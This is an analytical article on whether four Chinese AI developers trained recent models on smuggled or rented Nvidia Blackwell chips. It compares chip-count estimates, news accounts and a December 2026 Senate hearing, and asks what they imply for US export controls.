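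This would solve the smugglers' main problem, since inspectors would have seen working data centres, but it would be slow and expensive because someone would have to equip a real building and then empty it. Nvidia replied that such smuggling "seems far-fetched", which addresses the method but not whether DeepSeek had Blackwells.

The Information's figure of "several thousand" chips fits DePue's estimate. On 12 November, DePue's best estimates for the two V4 models added up to 3,000 to 4,000 chips, or 2,000 to 2,500 if DeepSeek trained both on one cluster. But "several thousand" would match almost any result between 2,000 and 9,000, and The Information was presumably describing all the chips DeepSeek had for the project, including those for experiments. The agreement rules out a large error in DePue's estimate for DeepSeek but does little to narrow the range.

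In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official gave Reuters a second account. The official believed that DeepSeek's Blackwells were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, but would not say how the company had obtained them, according to The Decoder. Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department responded. The Chinese government usually answers such allegations by objecting to the export controls, which neither confirms nor denies that the chips are there.

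The Information described a route and a rough number of chips, and the official added a location. If the official was right, the chips were in China, and somebody very probably broke US law, since nobody has reported a licence for them. A cluster for V4-Pro would draw about five megawatts at most, too little to stand out in a region with many data centres.

But the official may have relied on the same sources as The Information, or on its article, in which case the second account is weaker confirmation than it seems. The leak also came at a convenient time for DeepSeek's critics, hours after Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of improperly harvesting data from its models, as the Alliance for American Manufacturing noted. And according to reports around the leak, DeepSeek's new model was due within a week, but DeepSeek released V4 in April, though it may simply have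 postponed the release.

DePue's fingerprints support both accounts only on the type of chip. They are also more specific than a general claim about Blackwells, because V4-Flash and V4-Pro carry two different layouts. If smugglers supplied all of DeepSeek's chips, they must have moved at least a few eight-GPU servers and a few GB200-type systems. DeepSeek may instead have smuggled one type and rented the other abroad, which would leave the same fingerprints, though nobody has publicly reported that it did.

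V4-Flash is the easiest of the five runs to reconcile with smuggling, because its 125 to 188 servers could have arrived in many small shipments from different resellers. The 28 to 42 racks for V4-Pro are harder to ship, so a staged data centre like the one The Information described makes some sense for them.

### Moonshot AI

The allegations about Moonshot come from White House adviser Michael Kratsios, who spoke in July 2026 of chips in Thailand and GB300 servers. Ferreira reported that the US government claims Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds.

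Kratsios named the GB300 about four months before DePue published anything. Among Nvidia's Blackwells, K3's fingerprint fits only the GB200 and GB300, so DePue's result agrees with Kratsios's statement, which could not have been based on it. The match is less impressive because the GB300 was Nvidia's leading product at the time, and an official with only vague information might have named it anyway.

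Whether the chips were bought or rented hardly matters for the chip estimate, but it largely determines whether the arrangement was legal. If Moonshot or a Thai subsidiary bought the servers, then under the bureau's interpretation the seller needed a licence, even though the chips never entered China. If a Thai data centre owned the servers and rented them out, the bureau's opinions of 2009 and 2014 suggest that the arrangement was legal at the time. The government's claim includes both buying and renting, so part of the same cluster could have been legal and part illegal.

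Thailand could plausibly have hosted a cluster of the estimated size. Even 4,500 chips would need only 63 racks and less than eight megawatts before cooling, which a single commercial data centre can supply. Moonshot could also have used the chips under a contract, without having to hide them from inspectors. Splitting the training run between Thailand and several foreign clouds would have been much less practical, because the chips must constantly exchange results. If Moonshot used several sites, it probably trained K3 at one and used the others for experiments, reinforcement learning or serving customers.

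Moonshot might not have needed any Blackwells to train K3. Press reports have also linked the company to a cluster of 20,000 Hopper chips from Alibaba, a Chinese technology group that runs a large cloud business and has invested in Moonshot. If each chip ran at the speed of an H100 with 35% utilization, the cluster could train K3 on 23 trillion tokens in about 24 days.

Moonshot could have initialized K3 on Blackwells and done much of the training on the Hoppers, which is the best reason to doubt DePue's figure for the model. But access to a cluster is seldom exclusive. Moonshot had to serve the users of its older models, and a provider like Alibaba has many other customers for its chips. If Moonshot needed the Hoppers to serve its users, it had a good reason to train its largest model elsewhere. The fingerprint is the only public evidence that ties the Blackwells to K3 in particular.

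The Thai arrangement would be hard to repeat under the new rule. Exports of advanced chips to Thailand now need a licence unless they go to an American-owned company, and a cluster of 2,000 GB200s for a customer in Beijing is more than six times the TPP threshold. If Moonshot is still renting chips there, its provider has until February to get a licence for the service.

### MiniMax and Ant Group

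There is little public evidence of how MiniMax or Ant Group could have obtained Blackwells. Without DePue's fingerprints, there would be no particular reason to connect MiniMax-M3 or Ling-3.1-flash with Blackwells.

The estimated chip counts fit several routes. MiniMax would have needed only 63 to 75 ordinary servers. At $4.50 per GPU-hour, the converted Hopper price used earlier, renting 600 chips for three months would cost about $5.9 million. Many cloud providers outside China could fill such an order, and until November they could do so without asking the US government. Since renting was cheap, available and probably legal, MiniMax had little reason to risk smuggling. This argument about incentives would be weaker if Blackwells were hard to rent in the spring of 2026. A smuggler could also have moved 75 servers more easily than the hardware for any of the other four runs.

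MiniMax has been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026, so it has to publish accounts. Those could show how much it pays for computing power, but a total for cloud services wouldn't show which chips MiniMax was paying to use or where they were.

Ant Group's 1,100 to 1,650 chips would fill 16 to 23 racks. As a large financial company with businesses outside China, it could in principle have rented them, bought them through a subsidiary or obtained them from another Chinese company. The dates make renting, or an early purchase, slightly more likely. Based on the October release and DePue's assumed duration, Ant Group probably began the run in June or July, after the guidance of 31 May. By then, suppliers would have had clear notice that they needed a licence to supply new Blackwells to a subsidiary of a Chinese company. A subsidiary that had installed its chips before the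 guidance could have kept using them.

MiniMax and Ant Group together account for only about a fifth to a quarter of DePue's first total, so the lack of evidence about how they got their chips has a limited effect on it. That lack matters more for what anyone can fairly say about the companies. An article that lists all four companies as users of smuggled chips goes beyond the public record for these two.

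### The Senate hearing of December 2026

Nvidia's position on smuggling has changed since it called the DeepSeek account far-fetched. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, expressed regret and told the chairman, Tim Scott, that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as Huang's first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken the company's advanced AI chips to China. However, a day before the hearing, Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reported that Huang had admitted as much to House lawmakers during 11 hours of closed-door questioning.

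Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and data-centre companies, so a chip can change hands several times before anyone uses it. Senators from both parties were unconvinced. Scott raised the possibility of a cover-up, and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of increasing Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security.

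Huang's claim of compliance could be true even if chips are being smuggled on a large scale. If a customer in Singapore lies about where its servers will go, the customer has broken the law, but Nvidia may not have.

Huang's admission makes the smuggling route more credible in general, because it removes the objection that Nvidia, which knows its customers best, considers the idea unrealistic. But the reported statement includes no buyer, quantity or chip generation. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), much of the hearing dealt with Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. To connect those sales with DePue's estimate, investigators would have to trace particular servers from Megaspeed, or from another reseller, to a cluster that one of the four companies used.

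Some of the relevant records may become public. Gioino writes that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the government told the company about Megaspeed. The committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

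## How large 12,000 chips is

The 12,000 Blackwells in DePue's later estimate have about as much peak computing power as 30,000 H100s. OpenAI used nearly 60 times as much at the end of 2025, and smugglers had probably brought more than 20 times as much into China by then. However, those two larger figures cover entire stocks of chips, while DePue's covers only five final training runs.

### Converting Blackwells into H100s

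Analysts often compare chips by converting them into H100 equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. With the dense speeds listed earlier, a GB200 counts as 5 ÷ 1.98, or about 2.5 H100s, and a B200 as about 2.3.

The research organisation Epoch AI apparently also counts a B200 as 2.5 H100 equivalents. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a suspected smuggling case of 50,000 chips, 80% of them B200s, and counts them as 111,000 H100 equivalents. If the other 10,000 chips count as one H100 each, the 40,000 B200s must count as about 2.5 each.

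At 2.5 H100 equivalents per chip, the range of 7,000 to 22,000 Blackwells equals 17,500 to 55,000 H100s. The best estimates of 12 November, 6,600 to 9,250 chips in total, equal about 16,500 to 23,000.

### Other counts in the same unit

The table compares the 12,000 chips with other clusters and stocks of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides the figure for OpenAI, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* provides the figure for a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Grunewald (2026) estimates the number of licensed H200s in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* The figure for Huawei chips at DeepSeek comes from a leaked talk with investors, which Cunningham (2026) analyses in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

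| | H100 equivalents | 12,000 Blackwells as a share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips | 10,000 | 300% |
| 40,000 licensed H200s in mainland China | 40,000 | 75% |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 | 37% |
| ByteDance's 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia | 90,000 | 33% |
| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 4.5% |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee | 1.2 million | 2.6% |
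| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.7% |
| All AI chips in China, end of 2025 | about 2 million | 1.5% |

Two of these figures are calculated from shares that Epoch AI reports. Epoch AI puts smuggled chips at roughly a third of China's total computing power, which makes the total about 2 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Horinger at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, so Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million.

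DeepSeek's Huawei chips are the hardest to convert into Blackwell equivalents. Liang Wenfeng reportedly told the investors that the 16,000 chips equal about 4,000 Nvidia B-series GPUs. Cunningham finds that ratio reasonable for serving users, but estimates that training takes eight to ten Huawei chips to match one GB300. For training, DeepSeek's allocation would equal only 1,600 to 2,000 Blackwells. According to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, DeepSeek is apparently planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of newer Huawei chips, more than 40 times the 23 megawatts that Cunningham estimates for the 16,000.

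### Conflicting figures for smuggled chips

Epoch AI's 660,000 is the middle of a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its researchers estimated the total in two ways. They got about 530,000 by adding up the cases in indictments and press investigations, then adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling. They got about 700,000 by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the likely sales of each. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it may leave out some or all of DePue's 12,000.

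Epoch AI's central estimate is 466,000 physical chips, and the top of its range is about 1.1 million. Sizov instead credits the organisation with an estimate of about two million smuggled chips. Sizov's article links to an Epoch AI study of trade through Malaysia, but that study found a pattern consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. At that total, two million chips would cost only $1,500 each.

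The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*). Tom's Hardware converts this to "up to 1.5 million" GPUs in the headline of *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, a figure that implies one kilowatt per chip. A Blackwell needs about 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 880,000 of them. DePue's 12,000 would draw about 20 megawatts, or 1.4% of the SemiAnalysis figure.

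Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 chips into China in 2025 and that about half were Blackwells. DePue's estimate of 12,000 is less than a tenth of those roughly 140,000 Blackwells, so smuggled chips alone could have supplied all five runs.

### Comparing final runs with final runs

Comparing five training runs with OpenAI's whole fleet exaggerates the difference, because OpenAI uses most of its chips for other things. In 2025 it had about a million H100 equivalents on average and used roughly half for research and training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and training compute budget in 2024. If the share was the same in 2025, OpenAI's final runs used the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s all year.

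If DePue's five runs lasted 75 days each, together they used as much compute as about 6,000 H100s running for a year. On that basis, OpenAI's final runs used about eight times as much compute as the five Chinese runs combined. The gap is probably larger in 2026, since OpenAI committed to spending roughly three times as much on computing as in 2025.

The five runs also used a modest amount of compute in total, about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP if Kimi K3 was trained on 23 trillion tokens. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report any single model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly three times that total. At 35% utilization, Colossus 2 could in principle do the computation for all five runs in about a day.

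### From five runs to a company's whole stock

DePue's guess that the companies have spent billions of dollars on restricted GPUs depends on how much computing they need beyond the final training runs. Before a final run, developers test ideas on smaller models, generate training data and train some models they never release.

Denain and Wu measured the share of the research and training budget that goes to final runs. MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), another Chinese developer, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. To calculate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu used a formula much like DePue's and multiplied the GPU-hours by a rental price.

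| Company | Period | Spending on computing for research and training | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The MiniMax share is especially uncertain because it depends heavily on a guess about one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Cunningham separately estimates that the final run uses a fifth or less of a development programme's computing.

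It would be wrong to divide 12,000 chips by these shares, which would give 53,000 to 125,000, because the shares describe spending over a year, while DePue's figure is the number of chips in use during a run. A company could train a model on 1,000 chips for 75 days and use the same chips for experiments during the other 290. The final run would take 21% of the year's chip time, but the company would never need more than 1,000 chips.

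The next table corrects for this, assuming 75-day runs and $70,000 per chip. The last two columns add as much computing for users as for research and training, which was roughly OpenAI's split in 2025.

| Share for final runs | Chips for research and training | Cost | Chips including serving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.6% | 12,000 | $0.8 billion | 22,000 | $1.5 billion |
| 12.3% | 20,000 | $1.4 billion | 40,000 | $2.8 billion |
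| 9.6% | 26,000 | $1.8 billion | 51,000 | $3.6 billion |

In the first row, the chips that trained the models could also run all the other research in the time left over. The total therefore reaches the billions only if final runs use a fairly small share of the compute, and probably only if the companies also serve their users on restricted chips.

### Whether the American pattern fits the Chinese companies

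MiniMax's accounts confirm that a company's total computing supply can be much larger than what one final training run uses. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the $141 million in those accounts would rent 5,400 to 10,700 Hoppers around the clock for a year. DePue's best estimate for MiniMax-M3 is equivalent to only 1,250 to 1,500 Hoppers.

But this spending came before M3, and MiniMax's models still had Hopper fingerprints in April 2026. The company also rented rather than bought all its computing for research and training. If the labs' combined spending on restricted chips is in the billions, nearly all of it must come from the other three companies.

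Serving users may require few additional Blackwells. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, guess that Chinese developers often run models on domestic chips but rarely use them to pre-train large ones. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's business customers use about 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could process 11 to 17 trillion a day if they mostly ran V4-Flash. They could also do much of the reinforcement learning, in which chips spend most of their time generating answers.

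Cunningham concludes that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. If so, final runs take up a larger share of a Chinese company's Blackwells than of OpenAI's fleet, and the multipliers in the table are too high.

Experiments probably have the opposite effect. Engineers who plan to train on thousands of Blackwells need to test their software on the same type of chip, often while another model occupies the main cluster. Moonshot may also have Blackwells beyond those in Thailand. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites, it rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings.

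The four companies therefore probably have access to more Blackwells than DePue's total, but little evidence supports multiplying that total by five or ten. DePue's "billions" is plausible if it includes several years of Hopper purchases, but less convincing for Blackwells alone, especially since companies that rent chips pay only a fraction of the purchase price.

### Whether the export controls are working

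People who think the controls leak can cite the thousands of restricted chips that reached four prominent Chinese developers. Mowshowitz (2026) blames smuggling and remote access for greatly weakening America's position in *Jensen Huang Really Liked Selling China Advanced AI Chips*. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis call smuggling undeniable and cite trade statistics as support. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records its first destination, so servers that pass through Malaysia or Indonesia count as trade between the two only in China's figures. Many are ordinary servers that anyone may export, but an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 suggests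 that a substantial share are AI servers.

Others emphasise how few chips China has. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that China's shortage will get worse because demand is growing much faster than Huawei can raise production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It also estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. DePue's figures are consistent with a shortage, since each of the five runs used a cluster that would be small for a large American developer.

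McGuire holds both views, which are compatible because controls can let some chips through and still leave a country with far fewer than it wants. It is harder to say how many chips the four companies would have used without controls. They might still have used fewer than OpenAI, because China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10% of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Prices suggest that the controls, not only a lack of money, are limiting supply. In November 2026, sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the American price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). Buyers would hardly consider such prices if they could easily get the chips another way. But Epoch AI put the usual price of smuggled chips in earlier years at only 1.5 to 2 times the original price. The shortage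 may therefore have been much milder when the four companies arranged access to their Blackwells, and the high prices may partly reflect the new rule on overseas data centres. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) also quotes experts who think the recent restrictions are reducing access in the short term.

Unemployment Labs matched the newest models from five companies to Hopper. Some of these companies, such as Alibaba and Tencent, could afford a few thousand Blackwells, which is further evidence that Blackwells are scarce. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips, and Cunningham estimates that the run took about 33 days. By DePue's formula, about 4,000 GB200s could have done the same work in that time, so Meituan used roughly twelve times as many chips as it would have needed with GB200s.

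But a Hopper fingerprint doesn't show that a company lacks Blackwells. It may have built its newest open model on weights from an earlier one, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.7-Code, or used its Blackwells for models it keeps private. The evidence can also change quickly, as it did for Ant Group between August and October 2026.

How well the controls work also depends on what they are meant to prevent. China is far behind in total computing power, which is the right measure if the aim is to limit how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many users they can serve. But if the aim is to stop them from training competitive models at all, the controls fail even if only a small number of chips get through. If enforcement had stopped nine in ten of the Blackwells smuggled into China in 2025, about 14,000 would still have arrived. That is more than DePue's central estimate for all five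 runs, although the chips would have helped only if enough of them had reached the same data centres.
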